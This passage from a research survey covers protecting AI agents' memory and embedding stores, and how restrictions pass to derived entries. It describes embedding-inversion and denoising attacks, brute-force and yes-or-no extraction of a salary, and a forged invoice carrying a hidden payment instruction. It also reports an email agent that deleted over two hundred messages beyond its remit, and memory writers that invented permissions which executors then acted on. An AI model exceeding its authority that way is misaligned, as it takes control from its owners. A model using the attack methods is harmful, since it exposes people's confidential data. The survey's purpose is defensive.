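Such noise harms inversion far more than search. A GTR vector has 768 numbers and a length of 1, and the noise moves it by about σ√768, or 0.28. This shift is large enough to spoil the difference that the corrector relies on. But its direction is random, and a search score depends only on the vector's component along the query's direction, where the noise is about 0.01, so the ranking of results hardly changes. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested noise of this size on ten datasets. The noise changed a standard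 search-quality score, which runs from 0 to 1, by no more than 0.013, while the average word overlap between reconstructed and original texts fell from 91 to 40.

*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can undo much of this protection by first reducing the noise in the vectors. The paper assumes that the attacker sees only noisy vectors, even when embedding their own texts. Each comparison between a guess and the target therefore includes noise from both vectors, with a combined length of about 0.39.

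This assumption also makes it hard to train a cleaning network h. Ideally, training would minimise the squared distance between the cleaned vector h(y) and the clean vector z, but the attacker has only the noisy vector y. Wang and colleagues used a result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which gives a quantity with the same average value and no z in it:

|h(y) − y|² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

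d is the number of entries in the vector, and div h(y) measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. The first term penalises the network for moving the vector far, and the second for passing the noise through. If the network changes nothing, the first term is zero and div h(y) is d, so the total is 2dσ² − dσ² = dσ², which is the average squared length of the noise, as it should be. To score lower, the network has to remove some of the noise.

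The attack then inverts the cleaned vectors with vec2text. On GTR vectors of texts cut to 32 tokens, the results were as follows.

| Attack | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2text on clean vectors | 62.5 | 86.6 |
| Vec2text trained on clean vectors, used on noisy ones | 13.5 | 50.1 |
| Vec2text trained and used on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 58.1 |
| Cleaning first, then vec2text | 48.8 | 77.2 |

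Cleaning recovered 78% of the BLEU score the attacker would have had without noise. On GTE, an embedding model of a different design, it recovered 72%. Doubling the noise to 0.02 lowered the BLEU score for GTR only to 39.7, although the attack was trained on noise of 0.01.

The attack scored lower on unfamiliar subjects, but that did not restore the noise's protection. On questions from medical exams, it reached a BLEU of 48.7 on noisy vectors, against 66.9 on clean ones. On news texts, which averaged 61 tokens before cutting, it reached only 7.9 on noisy vectors and 10.2 on clean ones, so something other than the noise evidently protected them. Wang and colleagues also denied their attacker clean vectors to train on, a handicap many real attackers would not have, because anyone can download GTR and produce such vectors.

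Rounding the numbers in each vector is a simpler defence. Seputis and colleagues rounded them to 8 bits each, which also reduces storage. On one dataset, this cut the BLEU score of the reconstructions from 59 to 19 and left search quality unchanged to three decimal places. On short Quora questions, the BLEU score fell only from 36 to 27. However, they used inversion models trained on unrounded vectors and did not test an attack designed for rounding. Noise also looked effective until someone designed an attack for it.

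### Disguised and encrypted vectors

Other defences hide the embedding but leave it intact. One proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number. This has no effect, because an attacker can cancel out the number by dividing each vector by its length, as cosine similarity does.

A secret rotation of all the vectors looks more promising, but an attacker with enough vectors should be able to reverse it using Dar's method. The rotation changes every number and preserves every similarity, so search works exactly as before. The rotated vectors are therefore in effect the output of an unknown embedding model whose distances match those of a known model perfectly, and Dar's method estimates almost exactly this kind of transformation.

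Feng and colleagues propose storing vectors of queries that a document would answer, in place of the document's own. A language model reads each document and writes many short queries of this kind. Software sorts them into ten groups, picks one from each, embeds these ten *shadow queries*, and stores their vectors in random order. A separate table links each vector to its document, so when a user's question matches a shadow query, the system can fetch that document. For memo D, the index might contain the vectors of "When do next year's pay rises start?" and "New salary for Bob".

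An attacker who inverts one of these vectors gets a query rather than the document. The average word overlap with the original was 27, compared with 40 for noise and 91 for no protection. It rose to 34 when the attacker knew about the defence and tried to piece a document together from all ten queries. Search quality changed little on most datasets, but on a collection of arguments and counterarguments the score fell from 0.41 to 0.34. The system also has to store ten vectors instead of one and run a language model on every document.

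Low overlap is weak protection for a memo whose secret is one number. If the language model writes the shadow query "Bob salary increase to 74,000", inverting that query's vector reveals the fact as surely as inverting the memo's would. Across the ten datasets, a document's shadow queries together contained between 48% and 80% of its words, though the tests used documents cut to 32 tokens, so ten queries could cover most of each one. Each shadow query is also a derived entry, because the model wrote it with D in its prompt.

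Encrypting the database's files makes a stolen disk or backup useless without the key and doesn't change search results. But standard search software has to decrypt the vectors before comparing them, so this encryption does not stop an intruder in the running system or a database company that holds the key. Vectors can be compared while still encrypted, but this takes far more computation. Liu and colleagues list encrypted search among the protections they did not evaluate.

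### The vectors of the salary memo

Some of the four entries in the running example are more exposed than others. If the agent uses default settings, v represents 800 tokens of the memo, more than six times the length of the longest texts in the vec2text experiments. An attacker with the embedding model can easily establish the topic of this text by comparing v with the embedding of "salaries", and could probably recover some of its vocabulary too. The experiments give no basis for judging whether the attacker could also recover Bob's new salary.

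The vector of f is much easier to invert. "Bob's salary rises to 74,000" has 28 characters, about as long as the Quora questions that vec2text recovered almost word for word. Memory systems such as Mem0 are designed to break documents into short facts like this one. As an agent condenses a document further, each resulting vector becomes easier to invert, and the recovered text is more likely to be the part worth protecting.

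An attacker who has the wording but is unsure of the figure can also check it. They embed "Bob's salary rises to 50,000" and repeat this with each multiple of 500 up to 100,000. This takes 101 attempts, and only the right figure reproduces the stored vector. Someone who already has a copy of a document can use the same method to confirm that the store contains it, as Liu and colleagues point out for page images.

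Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings access controls and retention limits that suit the source text, and Liu and colleagues recommend protecting a page-image index like the documents it encodes. How much weight the law gives to possible recovery is a separate question. Operators have reason to follow the recommendations even for long chunks that current attacks reconstruct poorly, because a company cannot recall a copied vector, and attacks may improve. In 2023, noise of 0.01 defeated the best available attack, but anyone who copied a noise-protected index that year could have tried again in 2026 with a method that removes much of the noise.

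## The rule that a derived entry is as restricted as its sources

The inheritance rule makes every derived entry at least as restricted as each of its sources. Protecting a stored vector like its source text is one case of this rule, which applies equally to the vector v, the summary s and the fact f. Only Alice and Hana may read memo D, so only they may read these entries or get search results that rely on them.

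### The argument for inheritance

The argument for the rule has four steps:

1. A restriction exists to keep information from certain people or uses.
2. A derived entry carries some of the source's information.
3. The system storing the entry cannot reliably tell how much.
4. The entry should therefore keep the restriction until an authorised person releases it.

The company restricts D because of the salaries in it. If Omar learns from a summary that Bob will earn 74,000, the list of readers has failed, even though Omar never opened the memo. Some rules protect only the file. A ban on editing the signed copy, for example, doesn't control who knows the salaries, so this argument is no reason to extend the ban to a summary.

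Derived entries differ in how much they reveal about their sources. The fact f states a salary, while v may reveal little beyond the memo's topic. Entries that look like routine working notes can also reveal sensitive information. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group that shares one agent. While a member runs crystallography experiments, the agent saves that person's preferred methods and parameters in a shared "playbook". When another member later asks what the group is working on, the agent's answer reveals unpublished research. But some derived entries reveal nothing about their sources, such as the note about Alice's lunch that the agent wrote while D was in its prompt. The rule restricts that note too, which is reasonable only if the system can't tell it apart from the others.

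At present, agents mostly can't separate what is safe to share from what is sensitive. The agent in the crystallography example has no way to do this and saves whatever helps it do the task. A developer could ask a second model to judge each entry, but the models that Liu and Zhao tested accepted most of the unsupported memories they checked. The judge would also need information about what each reader already knows, because "Bob moves up two pay grades" reveals his salary to anyone who has the table of grades. This step of the argument is the most likely to weaken, because a reliable judge would make a narrower rule possible.

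The last step also assumes that mistakenly sharing an entry is harder to undo than mistakenly restricting it, since uncertainty alone is no more a reason to restrict than to share. If the system restricts a harmless note, Alice can open it to Omar tomorrow, but nobody can take back the salaries once he has seen them. The argument is therefore strongest where someone is available to release entries, and weaker where nobody reviews them and the restrictions become permanent.

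### The lattice rule

In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning put the rule into mathematical form for programs that handle secret data. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise her model as

FM = ⟨SC, ⊕, →⟩

SC is a finite set of security classes, such as "public" and "secret". The arrow gives the permitted flows: a → b means that information of class a may go into something of class b. The operator ⊕ combines classes, so a ⊕ b is the class of anything that contains information from both. A program that computes a result from sources of classes a₁ to aₖ may store it in a place of class b only if

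a₁ ⊕ … ⊕ aₖ → b

The classes form a *lattice* if → is a partial order, some lowest class may flow into all the others, and a ⊕ b is the least upper bound of a and b. An upper bound of a and b is a class that both may flow into, and the least upper bound is the one that may flow into all the others. The combined class is therefore only as strict as the sources require.

For reading permissions, the class of an item x can simply be R(x), the set of people who may read it. Information may flow from x to y if R(y) ⊆ R(x), meaning that everyone who may read y may also read x. The combined class of several sources is then the intersection of their readers:

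R(e) = R(x₁) ∩ … ∩ R(xₖ)

This is the least upper bound because any group whose members may all read every source lies inside the intersection. The agent made s from D alone, so s has D's readers. It made the planning note n from s and budget sheet B:

R(n) = R(s) ∩ R(B) = {Alice, Hana} ∩ {Alice, Omar} = {Alice}

Hana is barred from reading n because of the budget, and Omar because of the salaries. The software needs only the lists of n's direct parents, since s already carries D's list. If the agent later writes another note from n and the public canteen menu, again only Alice may read it. The order in which the agent read the documents doesn't matter.

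An intersection can also be empty. If the agent combined n with a file that only Hana and Omar may open, nobody could read the result. That follows correctly from the three lists, but a working system needs a way to handle it, such as refusing to write the entry.

Denning's model also covers information that passes without copying. One example in the slides is the instruction "if x = 1 then y := 1". If y starts at 0, anyone who sees y after the instruction runs learns whether x was 1, though the program never copied x into y. Something similar happens whenever a document's contents determine what an agent writes. Suppose Alice asks an agent to arrange a meeting with everyone whose pay the company has frozen. The entry "Meet Carla on Tuesday" contains no salary, but a reader who knows about the request learns something from the memo. A system that counts everything in the prompt as a parent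 restricts this entry correctly. But if the memo leads the agent to write nothing, there is no entry to restrict, and the absence of an entry can also reveal information.

### Which restrictions pass on

Limits on who may read a document are only one part of its protection. The same reasoning applies separately to each kind of restriction that keeps information from someone or something.

| Restriction on the sources | What a derived entry gets |
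|---|---|
| Who may read | The people whom every source allows |
| To whom a reader may disclose | The recipients whom every source allows |
| What anyone may use it for | The purposes that every source allows |
| When it must be deleted | The earliest of the dates |
| A duty to preserve | Usually nothing |

If a hospital may use one record for treatment and billing and another for treatment and research, it may use a summary of both only for treatment. If the company may keep B until December but must delete D by 30 June, it must delete n by 30 June. The argument applies to a deletion date when the date is meant to limit how long the company holds the information, because keeping f after 30 June would defeat that purpose just as keeping the memo would.

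A duty to preserve has the opposite purpose of keeping information available. If a lawsuit obliges the company to keep D, the company can still delete v, because anyone with D and the same embedding model can recompute v. Extending the duty to every derived entry would only leave more copies of the salaries in storage.

Summarizing D again might not reproduce the summary s, because a model makes random choices as it writes. If the lawsuit is about what the agent told Alice, s is itself evidence, and the duty covers it for that reason, not because it came from D.

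### Trust runs the other way

Secrecy rules stop restricted information from reaching open places, and trust rules stop unreliable information from reaching places where the agent acts on it. A derived entry is therefore as secret as its most secret source and only as trustworthy as its least trusted one. The trust rule, known as the low-water-mark policy, dates from a 1977 report by Kenneth Biba.

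Suppose the agent summarises D together with a salary survey from an unknown website.

| Item | Secrecy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Memo D | Secret | Trusted |
| Web survey | Public | Untrusted |
| Summary of both | Secret | Untrusted |

The summary takes the worse value in each column, and the two values come from different sources. A single "sensitivity" score can't record both values, so a system that tracks both needs two labels for each entry.

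Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *ClawMMU*, proposed a design that applies the rule mainly to trust. The name refers to the memory management unit, the hardware that checks a program's permissions at every memory access without looking at what the memory contains. In ClawMMU, every piece of an agent's memory has a label with four fields:

- the owner, who produced it;
- the scope, meaning the tasks and sessions that may use it;
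- the origins, meaning the items that went into it;
- the authority, meaning what the content may justify.

A derived entry gets the lowest authority among its inputs, and the agent may use the entry only where it may use every input. The design also counts the model as an input of the lowest authority, because instructions hidden in a web page can influence what a model writes. Everything the model writes therefore starts at the lowest level, called Evidence, which the model may read but the agent may not act on. It stays at that level until the owner approves it.

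Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a forged invoice containing an instruction to send all future payments to a new bank account. The agent summarises the invoice in its memory and weeks later proposes a payment to that account. The software traces the payee back to the invoice and blocks the payment unless the owner approves, whether or not the model treated the invoice as genuine.

The scope field would matter more for D. Each prompt belongs to one owner and one scope, and the agent may combine two scopes only if the owner explicitly allows it. If the salary memo and the budget were in separate scopes, the agent could not write the note n until Alice had considered the combination and let it read them together.

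### Withdrawing a source

ClawMMU also handles a source that the owner withdraws after the agent has used it. Finding every copy and derivative in caches, search indexes and backups is difficult, so ClawMMU checks each entry when the agent tries to use it. Every item has a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 1 whenever the owner revokes or corrects the item. A derived entry's label stores the counters of everything the entry came from, directly or indirectly.

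For example, when the agent wrote n, n's label would have recorded a counter of 0 for each of s, D and B. If Alice revokes D, its counter becomes 1. The next time a search returns n, the software compares the recorded 0 with the current 1 and stops relying on n's label. The same happens to s and f, while an entry made only from B stays valid. The current counters are stored outside the agent's saved checkpoints, so restoring an old checkpoint does not make n valid again. But the text of n is still in storage, so revoking D would not satisfy the duty to delete by 30 June.

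ClawMMU is so far only a design. Hu and colleagues plan to measure how many attacks succeed, how much delay the checks add and how often the owner has to approve an action. The frequency of approvals may determine whether people would use ClawMMU, because everything the model writes starts at the lowest level. They also state that the design does not guarantee that content the model can read stays confidential.

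### Four ways to treat derived items

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) applies the rule to reading permissions and tests it. The setting is a personal agent that takes part in private and group conversations for its owner. Each memory has an *audience*, the people present when the agent recorded it, which always includes the owner. Before each call to the model, the software identifies the set of people who can see the current conversation, V. It allows a memory into the prompt only if some authorised audience A includes everyone in V (V ⊆ A). If it cannot establish who is present, it allows only public memories.

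A memory derived from other memories gets one of four treatments. The table applies each one to n, where Alice is the owner and D and B each have their own list of readers.

| Treatment | When it applies | Effect on n |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | The sources can stay separate | Two notes: one from s for Alice and Hana, one from B for Alice and Omar |
| Intersection | The result cannot be split | One note, for Alice alone |
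| Declassification | An authorised person approves this particular item | Alice adds Omar to the people who may see n |
| Suppression | The record of sources is incomplete, or the agent could reach a source only through such an approval | No usable note |

Partition is worth trying first, because Hana and Omar each get a usable note and nobody has to approve anything. However, the agent must write each note with only one source in the prompt. If s and B are both in the prompt, either note could contain details from the other note's source.

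Approvals are deliberately narrow and don't extend to derived entries. If Alice approves n for Omar, an entry that the agent later writes from n is still restricted to Alice. The software also never merges approvals. If Alice has approved n once for Omar and once for Hana, n stays out of a conversation that includes both, because no single approval covers that group.

Taking the audience from whoever was present works for things people say, but less well for documents. If Alice pasted D into a chat with Omar, the rule would include Omar in the audience even though he isn't on D's list of readers, and the software would treat her mistake as permission. For documents, a system should take the audience from the file's own list.

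Liu tested two implementations on 10,000 computer-generated histories of conversations among several people. None of the 200,000 prompts they assembled contained a memory that someone present was not allowed to see. Ordinary search, which ignores who is present, put forbidden memories into 82% of its 100,000 prompts. The implementations should produce zero leaks because they exclude forbidden memories before the model runs. The result confirms that they work, but is little evidence of whether the rule is a good one. The 82% depends on the test histories, which contain many similar facts about different people, so it does not estimate how often real agents leak.

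When the history contained eight competing facts about other people, the implementations found 97% of the permitted evidence in their top five results. Ordinary search found 67%, because forbidden memories took up places that permitted ones could have filled. A stricter design that kept every conversation separate found 74%.

Liu planned a test to show that the rule also stops the agent from answering with a fact about the wrong person, but there were too few such answers to establish a difference. Ordinary search led to 7 in 9,984, and the two implementations led to none. The study therefore did not establish the joint conclusion Liu had planned.

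The treatment of derived items was tested much less than the control of reading. Derived items stayed available in all eight matched cases under intersection and in none under blanket suppression. The main support for intersection is a short proof that anyone allowed to read a derived item is also allowed to read every one of its sources. The proof assumes that the software has recorded all the sources and identified people correctly.

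### Ranked labels in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft's Copilot assistant already applies a version of the rule. An organisation defines *sensitivity labels*, such as Confidential and Highly Confidential, and ranks them by priority. A label can also encrypt a file so that only certain people can open it. Microsoft says that when Copilot creates content from several files, the result gets the highest-priority label among those files. For example, a proposal drawn from a Highly Confidential financial analysis and a Confidential brief on competitors becomes Highly Confidential.

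A ranking is simpler than an intersection, but it can admit readers whom an intersection would exclude. Suppose the company labels D "Payroll", which Alice and Hana can open, and B "Budget", which Alice and Omar can open. If Payroll ranks higher, n gets that label and Hana can read the budget figures in it. If Budget ranks higher, Omar can read the salaries. The ranking is safe only when everyone who can open files with the higher label can also open files with the lower one. Microsoft says that a higher priority usually means more restrictive permissions, but the ranking itself doesn't ensure that the higher label's readers are a subset of the lower label's.

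Copilot applies inherited labels in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026) reports, citing Microsoft's release notes of 1 July, that files Copilot generates also take the highest label in the data they refer to. Microsoft says an agent built with the Copilot Studio agent builder takes the highest label among its knowledge sources.

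Current documentation from Microsoft lists several exceptions:

- A label on a whole team or SharePoint site does not pass to the items inside it, so a summary of messages from a Confidential team shows no label.
- Copilot does not recognise labels that protect Teams chats and meetings.
- Copilot Chat does not recognise labels on data from plugins and external connections, such as Power BI reports.
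- Inheritance does not work for files whose encryption uses permissions that individual users chose, or that someone encrypted separately from the label.

In the last case, Copilot does not let the user send the text to a new file. It also withholds text when it identifies the right label but can't apply it, for instance because the new file is read-only. But when it finds no label, as with a Teams chat, it treats the content as unlabelled and allows the transfer. Microsoft's *Sensitivity label inheritance for Teams meeting artifacts* (2026) announced a change that narrows this gap for meetings. From mid-2026, transcripts, recordings and notes could inherit a meeting's label if administrators turn the feature on.

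An inherited label replaces a lower one, even one chosen by hand, but never a higher one. In an older version of its overview, Microsoft added that users could always replace an inherited label, or remove it where the organisation didn't require labels. Under that arrangement, a person who creates a file from D can loosen the new file's protection without asking whoever restricted D.

Copilot can also avoid creating a derived entry. If a file's encryption lets someone view it but not copy text from it, Copilot offers that person a link to the file and does not summarise it.

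A related product, Channel Agent, shows why the software has to check every reader. It answers questions in a Teams channel, where several people see the reply. According to Microsoft, it checks whether the person asking may extract the text, but not whether the others in the channel may. If Alice asked about next year's salaries in a channel that Omar follows, he could read an answer based on D. Liu's rule would exclude the memo because Omar is among the viewers. Microsoft warns the person asking about this risk and lets administrators turn the agent off.

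The three versions differ in what they pass on and in how far anyone has tried them.

| | ClawMMU | Audience-bound memory | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What passes on | Permitted tasks and sessions, and authority | Permitted viewers | A ranked label and its encryption |
| How sources combine | Only where all inputs are usable, at the lowest authority | Intersection | Highest-ranking label |
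| Who can loosen it | The owner | An authorised person, item by item | The user, according to the older overview |
| Status | Design | Research software | Commercial product |

Developers who build their own agents have to choose among such rules themselves. Microsoft warns in its guidance that, without an explicit requirement, development teams will make different decisions about which label an agent's output should carry.

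### Why the restriction belongs in a label

All three systems record the restriction outside the text the model writes. It would be easier to have the model write the restriction into the note or choose who may read each entry.

*Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a system of the first kind. The model that writes a memory also assigns it to one of four groups of readers: everyone, one user, everyone who uses a particular agent, or one user of one agent. One type of call may write only memories tied to a single user, but otherwise the model chooses the group. Its instructions are to store no passwords or identity numbers and to make anything not tied to one user or agent readable by everyone. Bob's salary isn't about Alice or her agent, so a model that follows these instructions could reasonably make f readable by the whole company.

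Restrictions written as sentences tend to change when a model rewrites its notes. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the long-term memories of two agents after they had processed earlier conversations. When the agents stored proposals that the user had never answered, they recorded 86% to 100% of them as confirmed facts. They also kept some proposals but dropped the conditions on when they applied. In the same way, "Share the salaries with Hana, but only until June" could become "Share the salaries with Hana".

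In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) recount a February 2026 case in which an email agent condensed its context and lost the instruction to ask its owner before acting. It then deleted more than two hundred messages that it was only supposed to review.

Cerruti and colleagues built a benchmark, EAL-Bench, to measure how often this kind of failure happens without an attacker. One model, the writer, reads an organisation's messages and keeps a memory of who may do what. A second model, the executor, is given only that memory and decides whether to carry out a request. A hidden program tracks the true permissions. Requests come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as the type of purchase, so that only one is authorised.

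In one case, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and later limits the permission to lunches. An accounting record then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record doesn't change anyone's permissions, but the writer adds refreshments to the stored permission. When someone asks for $6,000 of refreshments, the executor places the order.

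The researchers tested seven writers and two executors in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. They compared free text with structured records, which have fixed fields for each permission and its source. The writer either received the full history at once or updated its memory in steps, without seeing earlier messages again. The table gives averages across the three areas.

| Memory | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests carried out |
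|---|---|---|
| Free text, from the full history | 1.3% | 97.4% |
| Free text, updated in steps | 14.9% | 90.2% |
| Structured records, from the full history | 0.8% | 95.9% |
| Structured records, updated in steps | 27.7% | 94.5% |
| Structured records, rebuilt from the history every three steps | 4.3% | 96.0% |

When structured records were updated in steps, the memory writers created false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. Once a false permission was in memory, the executors acted on it in 99.0% of trials. When the researchers replaced the faulty memory with a correct one and changed nothing else, the executors carried out the unauthorised request in 1 of 390 trials. A more careful executor would therefore have helped little, because the memory it relied on was wrong.

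Some errors came from misreading, as with the caterer, and others from failed updates, where the writer tried to remove a permission but the change did not go through, so it stayed in memory. Telling the writers to record only permissions from authorised people cut unauthorised actions from 26.6% to 8.5% in purchasing, but raised them from 10.5% to 20.4% in cybersecurity, where failed updates were the main problem.

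Structure alone gave no protection, because a "readers" field that a model fills in is no more reliable than a sentence. When the model extracted only the changes and ordinary code maintained the list of permissions, unauthorised actions fell from 23.4% to 9.3%. But the share of legitimate requests that went through also fell, from 93.0% to 68.6%, mostly because the model missed permissions that people had granted.

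EAL-Bench uses invented organisations and tests permissions to act rather than to read, so its percentages don't carry over directly to D. Reading restrictions on files should be easier to preserve, because the file system already holds D's list of readers and software can copy it without a model interpreting anything. A restriction that exists only in conversation is harder to preserve. If Alice tells the agent "don't mention this to Omar", a model has to turn her words into a label, and it can make the same mistakes as the writers in EAL-Bench.

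### When the software drops the label

Ordinary code can also lose a restriction. *Entity-Collision* (Deng, 2026), a paper mainly about measuring search in agent memory, reports such a defect in Engram, an open-source memory system. Engram gives each memory an owner, and a blank owner means the memory belongs to the system and everyone may read it. A background process used a language model to extract facts from users' memories but did not record whose memory each fact came from, so the owner field stayed blank and everyone could read the facts.

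In Deng's example, a user writes a note about meeting Mallory at the Whitebridge. The note stays private, but everyone can read the fact extracted from it, which names the person and the place. Another user finds that fact by searching for "Mallory". The defect exposed the information in a form that is often easier to search than the original note.

Deng found the problem before it exposed any outside user's data. The fix was one line of code that copies the owner from the source memory to the fact. That is enough when each fact comes from a single memory. A fact drawn from two users' memories would have to be limited to people who can read all of its source memories, which one owner field can't express.

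The defect was serious because memories were public by default, so any step that created a memory without specifying an owner shared it with everyone. By contrast, Liu's design does not store a memory when the software can't determine who was present.

Deng also found leaks that copying the owner would not have fixed. To avoid duplicates, Engram compared each new memory with every stored memory, including other users', and silently dropped the new one if a very similar one existed. A user could write "Bob's salary rises to 74,000", search for it, find nothing, and conclude that someone else had already stored something very similar. No restricted text reached that user, and the system created no derived entry to label. As in Denning's example, one user's data determined what happened to another's. Deng closed this leak by comparing a new memory only with those that its writer may read.

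## When a derived entry should be less or more restricted than its source

The main objection to the inheritance rule is that restrictions accumulate, because the rule passes them on and never removes any. After enough rounds of summarising, an agent may hold a large memory that almost nobody is allowed to read. Security researchers call this *label creep*. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) warns that labels quickly become needlessly strict when a language model draws on many sources.

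### How fast restrictions spread

Suppose a share p of all source items is restricted, and an entry has a *fan-in* of f, meaning that f source items stand behind it. If the restricted items fall at random, each source is unrestricted with probability 1 − p. The entry stays unrestricted only if all f sources are, which has probability

(1 − p)ᶠ

| Share of sources restricted | Fan-in 4 | Fan-in 25 | Fan-in 100 |
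|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 78% | 37% |
| 5% | 81% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 66% | 7% | under 0.01% |

If one source in a hundred is restricted, an entry derived from 69 sources has an even chance of being restricted. Ameur and colleagues counted 24.8 parents per entry under the sound rule, but some of those parents were earlier entries with sources of their own, so the true number of sources per entry was higher.

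Inherited deletion dates also get stricter as an entry draws on more sources. If the deletion dates of f sources fall at random over the next T days, the earliest comes after T/(f + 1) days on average. Over a year, that is 73 days for an entry with four sources and less than four days for an entry with 100.

The formula overstates the problem when restricted documents cluster. Salary memos tend to come up in the same searches, so a prompt often contains several or none. If the 100 sources came in 25 groups of four, with each group entirely restricted or entirely open, the entry would stay unrestricted 78% of the time instead of 37%. Accumulating read restrictions also do little harm when the memory serves one person. Alice may read all her sources, so she may read every entry made from them, and the restrictions become a problem when she wants to share an entry.

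### Keeping sources apart

One remedy is to write each note from fewer sources. If 1% of sources are restricted and an agent writes 25 notes from four sources each, instead of one note from 100, about 24 of the 25 stay unrestricted. As with splitting n into two notes, nothing leaks between the notes if each has its own prompt. The drawback is that no stored note compares all 100 sources, so the agent has to make that comparison on request, for someone who is allowed to read them all.

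*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, FIDES, that keeps sources apart within a single task. When a tool returns data more restricted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool. FIDES could therefore file the summary s in Alice's private folder without reading it, then write Omar a note from budget sheet B that carries only B's restrictions. It could not write the planning note n this way, because n needs the content of both s and B.

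The researchers compared FIDES with a basic agent that keeps one label for its whole conversation, using 97 simulated tasks and OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking the agent.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, labels ignored | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Basic, labels enforced | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
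| FIDES, labels enforced | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

Enforcing a single label cut the basic agent's completed tasks by more than half in three of the four settings. In the fourth, travel, the agent lost none because many tasks used tools that the rules allowed even after it had read untrusted text. FIDES did worse on travel because the model often mishandled the variables, and a stronger model, o1, raised its score from 41% to 68%. The tests hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was secret. They therefore show how much a conversation-wide label reduces task completion, but give little evidence of how well FIDES would protect a salary memo.

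FIDES stops restricted data from flowing directly into places that outsiders can read, but an observer can still draw conclusions from the agent's choice of tools. If an agent reads a personnel file and then posts a job advertisement, someone watching can guess that an employee is leaving. To prevent this, the system would have to forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

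### Counting only the sources that mattered

Siddiqui and colleagues let an answer drop the labels of documents that did not influence it. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer, y, with all the documents in its prompt.
2. For a less restrictive label, the software removes the documents that the label does not cover and measures how likely the model would be to write y from the rest.
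3. If the loss is within a tolerance λ, the label qualifies, and the software tries less restrictive ones still.
4. The software chooses a qualifying label, runs the model again on only the documents it covers, and returns the new answer in place of y.

The measure in step 2 is perplexity:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th token of y. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1, and higher values mean the text was less expected.

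Step 4 is essential because perplexity averages over the whole answer. Suppose y has 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, and one of them is Bob's salary. Without D, the probability of that token falls to 0.001 and the others stay the same. Perplexity rises only from 1.11 to 1.15, which is within the tolerance of 0.2 used in one of the experiments, so the software would wrongly classify D as having little effect. But the second run doesn't include D, so the new answer leaves out the salary or contains a guess. The mistake makes the answer less accurate but doesn't disclose the memo's text.

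The choice of label can still leak information. Suppose a public notice announces a 3% pay rise for everyone, and Omar asks the agent about Bob's rise. If memo D also gives 3%, the notice alone supports the answer, so the answer is unrestricted. If D gives 8%, the answer is restricted. Omar can therefore learn whether the memo agrees with the notice by seeing whether he may read the answer. In *Beyond Labels*, Kozyri, Schneider and colleagues (2019) describe this problem in ordinary programs, where a label that depends on secret data can reveal that data. In *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2015) warn that labels that change as a program runs can open high-capacity channels for leaks.

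If the agent knows who will read the answer, it can skip the search and retrieve only documents that person may read. The search is more useful for memory entries, because when the agent writes them, it often doesn't know who will read them.

In one test, each question came with 14 documents, each with its own label, which gave 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible combinations. The search identified exactly the right combinations for 86% of questions. When asked which documents had mattered, the smaller model was right for 1.6% of questions and the larger model for 12.7%. Both were Llama 2 models from 2023, and current models would probably do better. On questions about news articles, a less restrictive label was possible in 647 of 3,465 cases, and the search found it in 57% of those cases using the smaller model and 39% using the larger. The search also requires extra model runs, and in the worst case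 their number doubles with each added document.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, apply a similar search to memory entries. Their software splits a session into segments with known sources, extracts possible memories, and identifies the segments that support each one. It then looks for the least restrictive label under which the memory still has enough support. If a session contains a user's public preference, a secret email and an untrusted web page, a label for the whole session would be secret and untrusted, but the preference can keep its own label, public and trusted. The search can return several labels when none is less restrictive than the others. For example, an entry that D alone or B alone would support could go either to D's readers or to B's.

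The AgentKernel procedure labels the memory but doesn't rewrite it from the permitted segments. The memory keeps wording that the model chose while it could see everything, so a wrong label can expose a secret directly. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that labels may be too loose when an attacker blurs the boundaries between sources. As a backstop, they limit which files and network addresses the agent's tools can reach. That could stop a tool from sending a mislabelled note to an unapproved address, but it wouldn't stop Omar from opening the note in the agent's memory.

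### Answers that carry little information

FIDES can also pass on a small amount of restricted information. A separate model with no tools reads the restricted text and must answer in a form that the software enforces, such as yes or no, one item from a list, or free text. The form becomes part of the answer's label, so an operator can allow a yes-or-no answer where free text would be blocked. An answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, which is one bit for yes or no and three for a list of eight. Costa and colleagues left the enforced forms out of their tests because most of the tasks did not need them.

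Limiting how much each answer reveals is not enough if people can keep asking questions. Suppose Omar knows that Bob's salary is a multiple of 500 between 50,000 and 100,000, which leaves 101 possibilities. He can find it in at most seven questions by asking each time whether it is above the middle of the remaining range, since 2⁷ = 128. The system therefore has to limit the total that each person can learn, though people can get around that limit by sharing answers. Even a one-bit answer may reveal the whole secret, as when someone asks "Will the company dismiss Bob?"

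### Releasing an entry

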